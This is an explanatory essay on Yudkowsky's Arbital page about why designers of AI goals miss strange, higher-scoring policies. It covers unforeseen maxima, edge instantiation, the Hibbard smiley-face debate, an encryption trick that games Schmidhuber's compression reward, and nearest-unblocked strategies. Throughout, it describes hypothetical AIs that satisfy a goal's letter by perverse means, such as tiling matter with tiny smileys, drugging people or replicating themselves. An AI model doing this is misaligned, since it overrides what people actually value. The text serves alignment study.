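# "Missing the weird alternative": Yudkowsky on why designers of AI goals overlook strange, higher-scoring options

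## The page and the problem it tries to explain

*Missing the weird alternative*, a short page that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a mistake people make when they propose a goal for a powerful artificial intelligence. Someone suggests a goal, such as producing smiles, imagines the pleasant things an AI would do to achieve it, and concludes that an AI with this goal would be safe to build. They overlook a stranger course of action that would achieve the goal far better but that nobody would want. Yudkowsky suspects that people make this mistake systematically, and he guesses at its psychological causes.

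Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals fit what people want. Alexei Andreev, who wrote the code for Arbital, recounts in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that Yudkowsky pitched him the idea for the site around the summer of 2014 and that the two started work in January 2015. They wanted a better Wikipedia, with a separate page for each concept. Because of that format, the argument is split across pages. The page on the weird alternative is filed under one on the "unforeseen maximum" and starts from that page's conclusions.

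The project ended in 2017. The team behind LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and AI, later worked with MIRI to move the project's public pages there (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). Yudkowsky's page is now on LessWrong and its mirror, GreaterWrong. The LessWrong team's 2025 reading list, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, dates this body of writing to about 2015 to 2017. It recommends 38 Arbital pages, including the closely related "Edge instantiation", but not "Missing the weird alternative".

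### The unforeseen maximum

A utility function gives every outcome a score. An agent that maximizes one chooses the available course of action, or policy, with the highest expected score, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In Yudkowsky's notation, U is the utility function someone proposes for the AI, and V is what we actually value. The proposer expects an AI maximizing U to follow a good policy, π1, but has overlooked another policy, π0, which scores higher than π1 on U and lower on V.

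Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* spells out how the reasoning goes wrong. The proposer thinks of some policies that an AI might follow; call this set Π_N. They compare the expected U of each, E[U|π] in symbols, and π1 comes out on top. They also judge that π1 would do good, meaning that E[V|π1] is higher than the E[V] they would expect otherwise. So a U-maximizer will probably do π1, π1 is beneficial, and building a U-maximizer looks like a great idea. But the AI searches a different set, Π_M. That set contains π1, and it also contains π0. Since E[U|π0] > E[U|π1], the AI passes over π1, and the proposer gets something they never considered. Three lines state the whole problem:

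- argmax over Π_N of E[U|π] = π1
- argmax over Π_M of E[U|π] = π0
- E[V|π0] ≪ E[V|π1]

Here "argmax" stands for the policy that gives the highest value, and "≪" means "is far less than".

The proposer may be right that π1 raises U, beats every other policy on their list, and makes the world better. The mistake is to conclude that the best policy they have thought of is the best there is, and further study of π1 won't reveal that mistake. Adding options to a list can raise the maximum score but never lower it, so a wider search can't improve π1's rank and may turn up a policy that beats it. The third line is a separate claim. An overlooked policy could be better than π1 by both U and V, so the argument needs some reason to expect the opposite.

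Suppose U is the number of smiles in the world. Happy people smile, so the proposer's π1 is to make people happy, with good jokes, good medicine and long holidays. As an illustration, if eight billion people each smile 20 times a day, they produce 1.6 × 10^11 smiles daily. The Arbital page gives two alternatives. One is regular doses of heroin, which might raise that number. The other is to ignore people and turn all matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. If each face is solid, one micrometre across and as dense as water, it weighs about 10^-15 kilograms, so one tonne of matter makes 10^18 faces, over six million times humanity's daily total.

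Trying harder at π1 does not close the gap. If everyone on Earth smiled once a second, they would produce about 7 × 10^14 smiles a day. That is less than a thousandth of what a single tonne yields, and the Earth has a mass of roughly 6 × 10^21 tonnes.

A speck in the shape of a smiley is not a smile by V, but its score under U is what matters. The example goes back to a suggestion by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that an AI could learn its goal from pictures of smiling people. A rule learned this way might give the highest score to anything that looks enough like the pictures.

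Testing the AI first would not necessarily reveal the problem either. During development the AI may have only a narrow set of options, Π_L, which does not include π0, so it does the nice thing because that is the best it can manage. Arbital calls the resulting failure a "context disaster" and notes that its formal statement is nearly the same as that of an unforeseen maximum, with the options the AI had during development replacing the options the programmer thought of. In a context disaster, people are falsely confident because they have watched an AI behave well and expect it to continue after it becomes more capable, whereas in an unforeseen maximum the proposer may have observed nothing and be reasoning entirely from imagination.

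### Perverse instantiation and edge instantiation

The broadest of the related ideas is "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for cases where an AI meets its stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. John Danaher retells two of Bostrom's examples in a summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin, and one told to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom also considers the obvious fix to the first goal, forbidding direct interference with the facial muscles, but the AI then stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

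Many readers ask why such a clever machine would not realize what its makers meant. Katja Grace answers in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book, that it would realize, but its goal is to make you smile, and that goal doesn't include what you had in mind when you wrote it.

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky describes the unforeseen maximum as a special case of perverse instantiation, and edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum. Perverse instantiation requires only that the AI satisfy the letter of the goal while defeating its purpose. It would still occur if someone foresaw the paralysed faces and built the machine anyway. An unforeseen maximum also requires that the trouble come from a top-scoring policy the proposer never considered. Edge instantiation adds the claim that such policies lie at the extremes of the space of solutions,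 where things look bizarre to us.

One reader asked in a comment on the Arbital page on unforeseen maxima whether the last two differ at all. They may often coincide in practice, but an overlooked option can be ordinary. An AI with the goal of raising a school's average marks might do best by sending the weakest pupils to another school. If the proposer had not thought of that option, it would be an unforeseen maximum even though it is not especially weird.

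The smile example shows why maximizing readily leads to extremes. If the AI has a fixed mass of material M and makes faces of diameter d, each face uses material in proportion to d³. The number of faces is then proportional to M/d³, so halving the diameter gives eight times as many. Because U depends on the number of faces and not their size, the best diameter is the smallest one the AI can make that still counts as a smile. Yudkowsky stresses that this is different from mere ambiguity. If "smile" were only a vague word, and the AI picked at random among the things it might cover, the result would sometimes be odd and sometimes normal, whereas maximizing makes it odd in a predictable direction, here toward tiny faces.

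The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can change, it will often set the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if we care about one of those. This usually happens because the variables compete for resources, so the system repeatedly gives up a lot of something the objective leaves out to gain a little more of what it measures. Yudkowsky's examples are a universe with the largest possible number of paperclips, which has no room for humans, and a drive for perfect human safety that leaves no human freedom. Russell compared the problem to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

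Russell's "often" is needed because optimization doesn't push a variable that has no direct or indirect connection with the objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a LessWrong post, notes that Russell's claim is not obviously true when the AI only has to bring its variables to certain plausible values, rather than maximize or minimize them. The post answers that optimizing to keep a quantity steady can be dangerous too.

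### What the argument assumes

All of this depends on the AI maximizing U. An AI that achieved a moderate amount of U and then stopped might well settle for π1. Another LessWrong post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, treats maximization as an open hypothesis and splits it in two. One version holds that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, will behave as if it maximizes some utility function. The other holds that AI systems will increasingly behave this way as they move well past the human level. A person can accept the second and doubt the first. Danaher also mentions a critic, Richard Loosemore, who objects that worries like Bostrom's assume a style of AI that developers need not follow.

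Even a modest goal can still lead an agent to extreme effort. In *Edge instantiation* Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose utility is 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 if it doesn't. Flooding the building can't raise the score above 1, but the agent can still raise its chance of success. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure of success after four buckets, and could be 99.99 per cent sure if it built copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron. Building them raises expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999, so a maximizer will do it, and its effort to become more certain has no natural end.

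The AI must also be able to consider more options than we can, since otherwise the proposer could check them all. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, illustrates this with a beginner at chess who faces a strong program. The beginner can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't knock the board over. We can't be similarly sure what an AI acting in the wider world won't do. Even an AI less competent than we are can surprise us if it searches possibilities that humans find hard to handle. A harder case is a plan that people wouldn't recognize as good even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner, for example, would have no idea that it cools a house.

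Finally, the problem arises only if U leaves out some part of V and nothing else in the AI supplies it. Yudkowsky thinks human values are far too complex to write down in full, though he concedes that if they were simple enough, the most extreme solution would be the one we wanted. He also assumes the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself lead the AI to care about what we meant.

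It is hard to say how likely all this makes the bizarre outcomes. Danaher, who takes Bostrom's argument seriously, admits he does not know what to make of so many remote possibilities. They may or may not become probable once an advanced AI exists.

### What the page adds

We can use the concepts of perverse instantiation, the unforeseen maximum and edge instantiation to see that policies like π0 exist and roughly where they lie among the options. On the page about the weird alternative, Yudkowsky asks why the proposer failed to see such a policy.

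People sometimes miss an option because they lack the knowledge to think of it. People in the eleventh century missed the air conditioner, for example, because they didn't know the physics. But the proposer had all the knowledge needed to think of the tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought of them, and anyone who hears the idea can see at once that a great many small faces outnumber a few billion human ones. It is therefore reasonable to look for an explanation in how people search for options.

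Yudkowsky had touched on this in an earlier essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. Blowing up the building would get her out. Yudkowsky writes that the wish sounds safer than it is because we never even consider plans to which we attach extreme negative value. Bostrom makes a similar point. In Danaher's paraphrase, human programmers have innate and learned filters that keep them from seeing certain possibilities, and an AI may lack those filters. The Arbital page expands Yudkowsky's passing remark into five candidate explanations, some about how people look for options and some about why they resist an option after someone else has pointed it out. It warns that if people find the objection unusually hard to accept, it is unusually likely to trip up the sponsors of AI projects or to block work on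 alignment politically.

Yudkowsky hedges nearly every claim with "alleged" or "arguendo" (for the sake of argument), and near the top he tells readers who don't yet believe that the oversight is dangerous to read about unforeseen maxima "first or instead". His stated reason is to avoid Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for the fallacy of explaining why someone came to be wrong before showing that they are wrong. A proposer may have the blind spot Yudkowsky describes and still have picked a goal whose best policy is π1. To show otherwise, a critic has to produce a π0 and argue that it scores higher.

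## Five explanations of the oversight

### Searching only for what we like

On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that people overlook strange ways for an AI to achieve a goal because they search only among policies they would like. Someone who wants to open a stuck jar might tap the lid or run it under hot water. Dynamite would also open the jar, but they won't think of it because they would hate the result. Similarly, when people ask how an AI could produce smiles, they don't think of turning the world into tiny smiling faces.

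Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky thinks people search for policies that score well on W, his symbol for what we intuitively want, which is related to V but not identical to it. If he is right, we would expect people to also overlook good policies that sound repellent, such as giving someone a mild disease to protect them from a deadly one.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about biology in an earlier essay, *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008). Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators would hold back their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Michael Wade later tested the idea on flour beetles by repeatedly selecting groups with few adults. The beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Yudkowsky argues that the biologists missed this possibility because they predicted the solution they would have chosen themselves. If your tribe were running short of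 food, you might propose that each couple have only one child, but not that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat the neighbours' daughters. Natural selection isn't constrained by the human aversion to that second option.

A reader, J Thomas, objected in the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism* that people short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours. Yudkowsky answered that some humans might well think of cannibalism, but his reader wouldn't and the biologists didn't. So the options a person overlooks depend on that person's preferences. This helps explain why some people do see π0. In its one-line summary of the unforeseen maximum, Arbital concedes that some science fiction writers saw it coming. The dependence on preferences also makes the explanation harder to test, because we would need to know a good deal about a proposer's tastes before we could predict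 what they will miss.

Yudkowsky himself raises another objection, that the argument seems to prove too much. If people could think only of what they would like, a chess player could never find the opponent's best move, since that is the move the player least wants to see. He offers two answers. First, taking the opponent's view requires a deliberate step, which someone with warm feelings toward an imagined AI may not take. Second, we can take this step only for some goals. We can easily imagine an opponent who wants us to lose, or an AI that kills us because it hates us. But none of our ancestors met anyone who wanted tiny molecular faces, so we may have no natural ability to think like an agent that does.

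These answers call for different remedies. If proposers only forget to take the AI's view, a reminder should be enough. If their ability to do so is limited, the reminder may lead them to imagine a villain's plan and still miss the tiny faces. Chess is also an unusually easy case, because the opponent's goal is the exact reverse of the player's, and the player can judge a position as usual and then flip the sign. That doesn't work for an AI that maximizes smiles, because it gives no weight to most of what we want rather than opposing it.

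### Not looking in strange places

Perhaps people also fail to search the weird parts of the policy space unless they make an effort. By "weird" Yudkowsky means that a policy breaks a generalization that usually holds in human experience. The generalization he has in mind is that "most problems are not solved with tiny molecular things," which is much broader than a rule that nobody wants smiles smaller than an inch. People rely on such generalizations without noticing, and they are usually right to, since a search that included every bizarre possibility would never end. But if edge instantiation is real, the policy with the highest U will tend to lie at an extreme, where these generalizations lead people not to look.

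Weirdness and unpleasantness often go together, as they do with the tiny faces, but either can occur alone. Regular doses of heroin are a terrible way to make people smile, but not a weird one, because everyone knows that drugs can make people feel good. A proposer who overlooks heroin probably does so because they dislike it. In contrast, someone who wants fewer complaints about a slow lift could hang a mirror beside it to give people something to look at while they wait. Nobody would object to the mirror, so dislike can't explain why someone would miss it. Weirdness can, because the mirror breaks the generalization that people stop complaining about a wait when the wait gets shorter.

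The problem with this explanation is that people have many generalizations, and a policy can break one while fitting another. Doctors often solve problems with molecules, and heroin is a molecule. Someone who has spent years thinking about molecular machines may not find a molecular smiley face weird. Calling a policy weird only after people have missed it also doesn't explain why they missed it. A fair test would be to have one group rate how strange various policies are, then see which ones a second group overlooks.

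### Mistaking a good policy for the best one

Yudkowsky's next suggestion is simpler. Someone may notice that π1 increases U and conclude straight away that an AI maximizing U will do π1. They have shown the first of these statements and need the second:

- E[U|π1] > E[U|doing nothing]
- E[U|π1] ≥ E[U|πk] for every policy πk that the AI could carry out

Showing that an option beats one alternative takes a single comparison, but showing that it is the best option requires a search through everything the AI might do. A proposer who doesn't notice the difference will never start that search. Yudkowsky discusses the same mistake in *The Third Alternative* (2007), using the argument that parents should encourage belief in Santa Claus because it gives children a sense of wonder. Even if Santa is better than nothing, he may not be the best source of wonder. Parents could take their children to see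 a Space Shuttle launch, or give them science fiction novels.

He found a clearer case among people who had proposed goals for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he describes advocates of "complexity" as the only goal such an AI would need. When he asked about a mother's love for her children, they replied that the AI would encourage the relationship because it would see how complex it was. Yudkowsky answers that an AI really trying to maximize complexity would also check whether anything else was more complex.

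A proposer may also picture the AI as wanting only a moderate amount of U. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says people sometimes seem to imagine an agent that produces U "as a hobby", so long as nothing more important comes along. Such an agent has no reason to look beyond π1, but one that chooses every action by its expected U has a reason to, because any time or material it spends on π1 is unavailable for something that scores higher.

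This hobbyist picture is a mistake only if the proposer has agreed that the AI will maximize U and then imagines something milder. A proposer who doubts that advanced AI systems will maximize anything may have considered the matter and disagreed with Yudkowsky.

In support of this explanation, Yudkowsky says that proposers seem not to have searched at all, rather than searched and found nothing. People who think the argument is already complete would do this, but so would people who stopped searching because, for example, they had found a policy they liked.

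### Arguing for the policy we want

Yudkowsky reports that people who are shown a better policy resist it much more than they would if they simply hadn't realized one might exist. A search that is too narrow, or that never began, can explain why a proposer doesn't see π0, but not why they go on defending π1 after hearing about π0. His remaining two explanations are mainly about this resistance.

Failing to see an option and resisting it can overlap. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky blamed Bill Hibbard's disbelief in the tiny faces partly on the habit of thinking only of options one likes, even though Hibbard had already heard of the faces.

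Suppose you want a raise. Telling your boss that you like money probably won't work, so you argue that a raise would make the project more efficient. You started with the action you want and looked for a way to connect it to someone else's goal. Yudkowsky suspects that people have an instinct for this kind of argument and apply it to AI. Someone who likes policy π1 argues that it is an excellent way for the AI to achieve its goal, U. Such an argument may persuade a boss, but it won't persuade an AI that calculates the expected U of each policy itself.

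Once the proposer is arguing like this, π0 becomes a threat. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky compares political arguments to soldiers because people feel they must support every argument on their own side and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy. He thinks a proposer may treat π0 as an enemy soldier, disliking it at once, looking for reasons why it would really be bad for U, and ending up believing them.

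Yudkowsky had written earlier about how easily people can make a goal seem to support what they already want. *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007) gives the example of someone whose principles call for giving everyone a laptop. With a million dollars, they could buy one gem-studded laptop for themselves or give away 5,000 laptops that cost $200 each. Simple arithmetic shows which choice serves the principle. Most real decisions are much less clear, so people can more easily argue for the option that suits them.

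The same motive can end a search early, so it also explains some failures to see π0. In *The Third Alternative*, Yudkowsky observes that people trying to help others will keep looking for a better policy if the best one they have found is a burden to them, but will stop if they find a convenient one that does some good. As a test, he suggests imagining that someone shows you a better alternative to your policy, and asking whether you would be glad or would feel a flash of reluctance. He also recommends spending five minutes, timed by an actual clock, trying to think of a better alternative.

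Yudkowsky assumes that people are more persuasive when they believe what they are saying, and that we evolved to deceive ourselves for this reason. Michael Vassar asked for evidence of this in a comment on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. His impression was that research on deception had fairly soundly refuted the idea, since most people detect lies about as well as chance. If listeners can't tell a liar from an honest speaker, the liar gains little by first fooling himself. People might still defend convenient policies, but something else would have to explain why they believe their own arguments.

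The replies that Yudkowsky says he received do not quite fit this explanation either. A proposer who treats π0 as an enemy soldier should argue that π0 is bad for U. On the page about edge instantiation, Yudkowsky reports two other responses. Some people offered to change the goal to rule out the disaster, or said that of course they would have written it that way. They had accepted that π0 scored higher on the original U. Others said that the AI would not misinterpret its instructions so badly. This is closer to the prediction, but it is a claim about which goal the AI would have, and a person could believe it without having any stake in π1.

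There is some reason to expect motivated reasoning in this field. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), an article by a former researcher on cognitive biases, argues that bias has more influence where people have less direct evidence, as they do when theorizing about AI alignment. This applies to the critic as well, since someone who has spent years warning about unforeseen maxima may find it hard to give up the idea.

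### The apple pie problem

Yudkowsky's last explanation concerns goals that people admire. Someone proposes that an AI needs only one goal, something very good "like democracy or freedom or apple pie". A critic describes a bad way of achieving the goal, and the proposer reacts as if the critic had attacked the goal itself.

He describes three ways this might happen. The proposer may feel that calling U the only goal an AI needs is the highest praise they can give it, so anyone who declines to say it is being disloyal to U. They may confuse "U is wonderful" with "an AI that maximizes only U would do good", and take a denial of the second as a denial of the first. Or they may hear the description of π0 as a reason to reject U altogether. A universe containing only apple pie would be a poor one, but that is no reason to think apple pie is bad or to leave it out of the AI's goals.

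People who propose U sometimes reveal, when they defend it, that they value other things too. The advocates of complexity in *Fake Utility Functions* recommended their goal by saying that it would lead mothers to love their children. Yudkowsky points out that if they cared only about complexity, they would instead have praised a mother's love for increasing complexity. They were using a value that they had left out of U to show that U was enough. He makes a related point on Arbital, that someone who imagines an AI pursuing U may never notice how many of their other values they are relying on, because they have already used those values to rule out the bad ways of achieving it.

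This explanation applies only to goals that people admire. It doesn't explain why someone would overlook the chance that an AI will flood a building to keep a cauldron full, since people don't admire full cauldrons. Admiration also doesn't always have the effect that Yudkowsky describes. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a forum post, proposes that every superintelligence should have the single goal of maximizing how free people feel, measured by adding up each person's freedom score between 0 and 1. Although this goal seems to fit the apple pie problem well, the post asks what would stop the AI from giving people drugs or brain implants that made them feel free. As a safeguard, it would require the AI to answer questions honestly, so that people could ask whether it was drugging them. This may not work, but the post identifies a π0 without a critic's help, keeps U as the main goal, and admits that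 the whole idea might be fatally flawed.

### Telling the explanations apart

All five explanations could be true at once, even of the same person, but they lead to different predictions. Yudkowsky doesn't state these predictions, so the ones below are inferences from his account.

| Explanation | What should help the proposer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People search only for policies they like | Asking for ways to increase U that they would hate | They miss harmless policies as often as equally strange harmful ones |
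| People don't search strange places | Asking for bizarre ways to increase U | They miss heroin as often as tiny faces |
| People mistake a good policy for the best one | Asking "does anything score higher?" | They search hard and still find nothing |
| People argue for the policy they want | Removing whatever they gain from π1 | They see and accept π0 no more easily for goals they don't favour |
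| The apple pie problem | Assuring them that U can remain one of the AI's goals | They resist just as much when U is dull |

The easiest test would be to ask proposers whether anything scores higher. If they have only mistaken a good policy for the best one, many of them should think of heroin or something like it within minutes. If they try and fail, something is restricting their search. The kinds of policy they miss would then suggest whether the cause is their dislike of a policy or its strangeness.

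Results for goals that people don't favour would be harder to interpret. Someone who dislikes a goal has a motive to look for its flaws, and may also feel less warmly toward an AI that pursues it, which could make it easier to take the AI's view. A better test would keep the goal fixed and change who benefits from π1. In the earlier example of a school's average marks, suppose π1, the pleasant policy, is to hire tutors. If tutors looking for work are more likely than other people to overlook sending weak pupils elsewhere, or argue harder against it, that would support the persuasion explanation.

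Yudkowsky reports no such tests. He writes that the resistance has been "empirically observed", but doesn't say how many people resisted or how many changed their minds. He concedes that ordinary stubbornness in argument might account for some of it. Proposals are also a biased sample, because people who think of a goal, notice a terrible way to achieve it and drop the idea don't usually publish anything. The proposals that reach a critic therefore come disproportionately from people who missed π0, even if most people see it easily.

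The proposers may also have understood the objection and had reasons to reject it. They might believe that the AI won't be a maximizer, that π0 won't be available to it, or that it will learn a better version of U than the critic assumes. Yudkowsky might have trouble distinguishing a proposer with such a reason from one defending a favourite policy. One test could be to show the proposer a π0 for a goal that somebody else proposed. A person who sincerely believes that a clever AI would understand what its makers meant should say so about a rival's proposal too.

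## The proposals the page cites, and what their authors replied

Yudkowsky's Arbital page cites two goals that people had proposed in a publication or a talk. One was to train an AI to treat smiling faces as a sign of a good outcome, and the other was to have it maximize its gains in compressing what it senses. Yudkowsky credits the smiles proposal to J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI* and to an unnamed person who published it with the ACM, a society for computing professionals, and later changed their mind. The page gives no quotation or page number for Hall, so the attribution rests on Yudkowsky's word. The unnamed person is almost certainly Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Yudkowsky names him on the page about edge instantiation, and the two had argued publicly about the proposal since 2003.

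### Hibbard's loving machines

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines*, a 2001 column in the ACM publication *Computer Graphics*, proposes an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Hibbard wrote that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He wanted to shape machines' values instead. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behavior and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict and value people's future happiness, health and wealth.

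This is much broader than the pictures and video of smiling faces in Arbital's summary. Hibbard also looked for ways his idea could go wrong. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, such as average human happiness, because that might reward the machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also noticed that a machine that wanted our company might force itself on people who would rather be alone. Both are examples of a π0, and Hibbard described them in the column that Yudkowsky treats as a case of missing one.

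In May 2003 Yudkowsky raised two more weird alternatives on a public mailing list. An AI with Hibbard's goal could give people "euphoride", evidently an imaginary drug that causes euphoria, or it could build quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The AI would seem to work until it had the power to do this. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that a mind which grabs whatever satisfies its immediate values isn't intelligent. He argued that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that connected happiness with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He said that a baby's love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. He also said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but nothing in his model of the world suggested drugging her or replacing her with a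 doll and a tape recording.

The comparison depends on an AI's values growing as a child's do. Hibbard presumably cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so he already has a reason to reject the doll. An AI that valued only the sound would need some other reason. A better model of the world wouldn't provide one, and would only help the AI work out that tape recorders are a cheaper source of the sound.

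### Would a superintelligence mistake a smiley for a smile?

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted Hibbard's column and asked whether an AI built that way would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected more sharply that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

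In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky answered that an AI doesn't look over its code and hand it back if the goal is wrong, because "The AI *is* the code." He argued that calling the result stupid only measures how far it is from what we wanted. He admitted that he had made this mistake himself for some years.

He then said that being able to tell two things apart is different from putting them in different categories. Any capable AI could tell a molecular smiley from a smiling person, but it might still count both as smiles. *Magical Categories* points out that people do something similar. Someone classifying artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

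An AI that learns a category from labelled examples has to choose among many categories that fit them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he couldn't trace to a source and that may not be true. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

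Suppose people label three human smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. Both "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these labels. The two categories differ only on things outside the examples, such as molecular smileys, which the AI can't make until it is powerful. More examples would rule out some categories, but a vast number would remain after any realistic number of examples. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. How the AI learns determines which of the remaining categories it picks.

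This answers the charge of contradiction, since an AI could be extremely capable and still have learned the wrong category. But it doesn't show that the AI would learn the wrong one. We can't infer from the number of possible categories which of them a learning method favours, and it might favour the ones that people use. Edge instantiation is another reason to worry, however, because a recognizer that classifies almost everything correctly could still misclassify the one thing a maximizer decides to mass-produce.

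Hibbard replied in another *Re: Two draft papers* email, of 15 June 2006, that people broadly agree about what is human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He was relying on a newer design, published in 2004. In it, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. A second set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness the first set recognized. Hibbard now rejected the fixed recognition he had proposed in his 2001 column, and said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from that column.

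Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the designs. He argued that an AI that learned what agreement is from examples might fill the galaxy with molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard assumed that designers could reward the AI for real agreement, but Yudkowsky asked how they would do so without rewarding the outward signs of agreement instead. He complained, fairly, that Hibbard had described no algorithm that avoided the problem. Hibbard's complaint was also fair, since Yudkowsky had attacked particular bad algorithms and never shown that learning from rewards must fail in general.

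### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard eventually decided that his idea was wrong, but for a different reason. By 2008 he wanted the AI to value people's long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that such an AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and cited earlier descriptions of the general problem by Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, and said that admitting the true error made it moot.

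Hibbard had by then written a paper to replace the old idea. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of his own writings, the paper won an AI safety prize from the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI, and he joined MIRI as a research associate in December 2012.

Arbital is therefore right that the ACM author changed his mind, but readers could easily think he had accepted the molecular faces objection. He accepted something closer to the "euphoride" objection he had dismissed in 2003, since drugging people is one way to make them easier to satisfy.

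### Schmidhuber's compression goal

The other proposal came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, director of the AI institute IDSIA. Arbital reports that in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit he recommended scoring an AI by how much it improves at compressing what it senses, and called this the best and most moral goal it could have. He expected such a goal to lead to science and art.

Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which one can recover the original. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2009) gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which fits in a short piece of code and greatly shortens the description of many falling apples. The AI earns reward for improving its compression, so it gets nothing from pure noise, which it can never compress, or from a pattern it already knows, which it can't compress any further. The most rewarding data would look like noise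 at first and then turn out to be very simple.

Yudkowsky, speaking from the audience, described a way to manufacture such data. A device picks a secret key, encrypts a highly regular stream of 1s and 0s, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key. Suppose the stream is a billion zeros and the key is 256 bits long. Until the key arrives, the AI can't do much better than store all billion bits, since guessing the key would take far too long. Afterwards it needs only the decryption program, the key and the instruction "a billion zeros", which might take 10,000 bits in all. If L(x) is the length of the shortest description of the data x that the AI can find, then

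L_before(x) − L_after(x) ≈ 1,000,000,000 − 10,000 = 999,990,000 bits

The AI has removed 99.999 per cent of the description, and the device can pick a new key and start again, producing new puzzles as fast as the AI can take in data. Science can't match this, because discoveries take time and much of what a telescope records is noise that no theory will compress.

Newton's law, like the key, is a short piece of information that makes a great deal of data easier to compress. Someone might object that being handed a key isn't learning, but to reward the law and not the key, Schmidhuber would have to add a criterion besides compression to the goal, such as whether the data came from nature or whether the discovery was useful to anyone.

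Arbital records no reply from Schmidhuber, but his papers suggest one he might have made. They present compression progress as an account of curiosity in infants, mathematicians and comedians as well as machines. His *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) also mentions external rewards, which an agent can plan for better once it knows the regularities in its world. An AI with other rewards to pursue might not spend its time watching an encryption device. This defence works only if compression is one goal among several, and Arbital describes Schmidhuber as proposing it as the AI's utility function.

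A version of the objection appeared in print within about a year. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Moshe Looks (2010) noted that some things are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but not to humans, and credited the point to another researcher, Rayhawk.

These cases are weak evidence that people systematically fail to imagine strange options, because there are very few of them and Yudkowsky chose them. He told Hibbard that the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people, and that he had searched Hibbard's articles for a suitable passage because most people who made the mistake had done so in conversation or by email. He called the source a peer-reviewed AI journal, although Hibbard introduces the piece as a column and sketches the technical idea in a few paragraphs. Hibbard also thought of several bad outcomes himself and answered the ones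 Yudkowsky suggested with an argument. He may have been mistaken about how AI systems learn, but that is different from failing to think of an option. We don't know whether Schmidhuber had considered anything like the encryption device.

### Why forbidding the bad option is a weak reply

Someone who agrees that π0 would be a disaster might propose forbidding it. Arbital calls the problem with this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Whatever gave π0 a high score under U probably gives similar policies high scores too. If the designers forbid π0 and change nothing else, the AI searches the remaining policies by the same standard, and the highest-scoring one will often closely resemble π0.

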